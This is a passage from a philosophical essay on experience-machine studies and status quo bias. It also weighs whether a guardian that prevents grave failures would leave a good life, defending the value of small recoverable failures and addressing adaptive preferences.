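Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether the status quo affects people's reactions to Nozick's experience machine. The results are also relevant to struggle, since people may value a life of real effort partly because it is the life they know.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the usual question by asking students whether they would like to leave the machine if they learned that they had spent their whole lives in it. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions, which differ in what the students hear about their real lives. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original question and several variations. In one, people advised a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more.

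| Question | Chose reality | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers: Nozick's original case | 84% | 16% |
| De Brigard: leave the machine for an unknown life | 54% | 46% |
| De Brigard: leave it for a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| De Brigard: leave it for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Weijers: advise Boris, who is happier in the machine | 45% | 55% |
| Rowland: advise Boris, who would be equally happy in either | 90% | 10% |

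The Monaco result is the most surprising, because half the students turned down both reality and great wealth. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes such reactions to status quo bias and risk aversion. But he had only 24 students for each version, so the 13 per cent who chose prison were three people. Leaving the machine would also mean the students lost everyone they seemed to know.

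In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to enter an experience machine. In a second group of 101, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so. Some apparent attachment to the status quo may therefore be attachment to other people.

Weijers also broke down the difference of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Boris's. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and saying that the stranger had already lived half his life in a machine for the other 12. So the status quo has an effect, but probably not one large enough to explain most people's preference for reality.

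Rowland's results in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) make this more likely. In Weijers's scenario, Boris was much happier in the machine, so people who valued both reality and pleasure might have chosen the machine for the pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that participants weren't given the option of answering that the lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

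Together the studies suggest that many people care about living in reality but would give it up to escape misery. If they feel the same way about striving without a guardian, they value it but would give it up to avoid prison. Nobody has tested this. A test would also need to cover whether people would let someone else go to prison so that they could strive, since the sick children suffer while the researchers strive.

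### Keeping only the small failures

The defender's best reply is to value only small failures that people can recover from, such as losing a chess match or burning a loaf of bread, as part of a good life, and to give no weight to anything people might gain from an atrocity such as a massacre.

She has to say "no weight" rather than "little weight". Suppose that each death in a massacre is a million times as bad as one small moral insight is good. If the massacre kills 1,000 people, it would take one billion insights to balance the loss. But if eight billion people hear about it and each gains one insight, the gain is eight times the loss. To avoid approving of the massacre, she has to leave those insights out of the calculation. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because a man who became kinder after his neighbour's murder can be glad that he changed without thinking that this counts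 in favour of the murder.

Her position also passes the reversal test. She wants as few grave failures as possible, so she isn't defending today's level of them. People already adjust the number of small failures in both directions, and nobody has to claim that one level is right for everyone. A chess player who wins every game looks for stronger opponents, and a beginner who always loses looks for weaker ones.

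This concedes most of what the critic wanted. The guardian should release the formula immediately, stop the massacre and repair the surgeon's mistakes. People would lose the chance to cure fatal diseases or end slavery, which are among the achievements they most admire. The defender may regret that loss, but she can't want disease and slavery to continue so that people can overcome them.

She doesn't concede that achievement is worthless, and the critic need not have thought it was. Someone like Hurka gives up very little by accepting the reply, since he never thought a good life required people to need doctors. People who think a failure has to be terrible before overcoming it can matter would give up much more.

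The defender still has to say which failures count as small. Suppose two bakeries go bankrupt in the same month. One owner has savings and calls it a bad year, while the other borrowed against her mother's house. Similarly, a country's recovery from a famine doesn't help the people who starved. The defender should therefore ask whether each person who bears a failure can recover from it and whether that person accepted the risk. By this test, many mistakes by governments and companies would be too serious for the guardian to ignore.

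### Praise of struggle as a consolation

Critics may also suspect that people praise struggle because they have never been able to avoid it. Their preference for struggle would then be an adaptive preference, one that people form because the alternative is out of reach. The fox in Aesop's fable can't get at the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. Every life so far has contained illness, failure and loss. It is more comforting to believe that these made us deeper than that we were unlucky, so the belief that suffering deepens people would be popular whether or not it was true.

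A comforting belief may still be true, so its origin doesn't settle the matter. What people do once they can avoid a hardship is better evidence. Before the 1840s, surgeons usually operated without effective anaesthetics, and some of their patients must have shown great courage. Hardly anyone now refuses an anaesthetic to show that courage, but people still climb mountains when they could take a helicopter to the top. If anyone once praised the pain of surgery for building character, that praise was probably consolation, but the praise of climbing seems not to be.

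This evidence isn't perfect, because people give up things that are good for them for something easier, as many do with exercise, and keep bad things out of habit, as the Californians did with their power cuts. It helps to look at what people choose for those they love. A father who says that childhood hunger made him strong will still feed his children, but he may well let them lose at cards and expect them to do their own homework. His choices fit the defender's reply better than what he says about hunger does.

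People who praise their hardships in public have usually survived them and done well afterwards. A parent whose child died in the year before a cure was found would be a better person to ask whether searching for it was worth the delay.

Adaptive preferences could also mislead people living under a guardian, so their contentment would be no better evidence than the pride of people who had always struggled. The best judges would be people who knew both lives well, as Mill thought about pleasures, but nobody has lived under a guardian yet. The mathematicians of 2026 come closest to knowing both, but children's lives did not depend on the proofs they were looking for.
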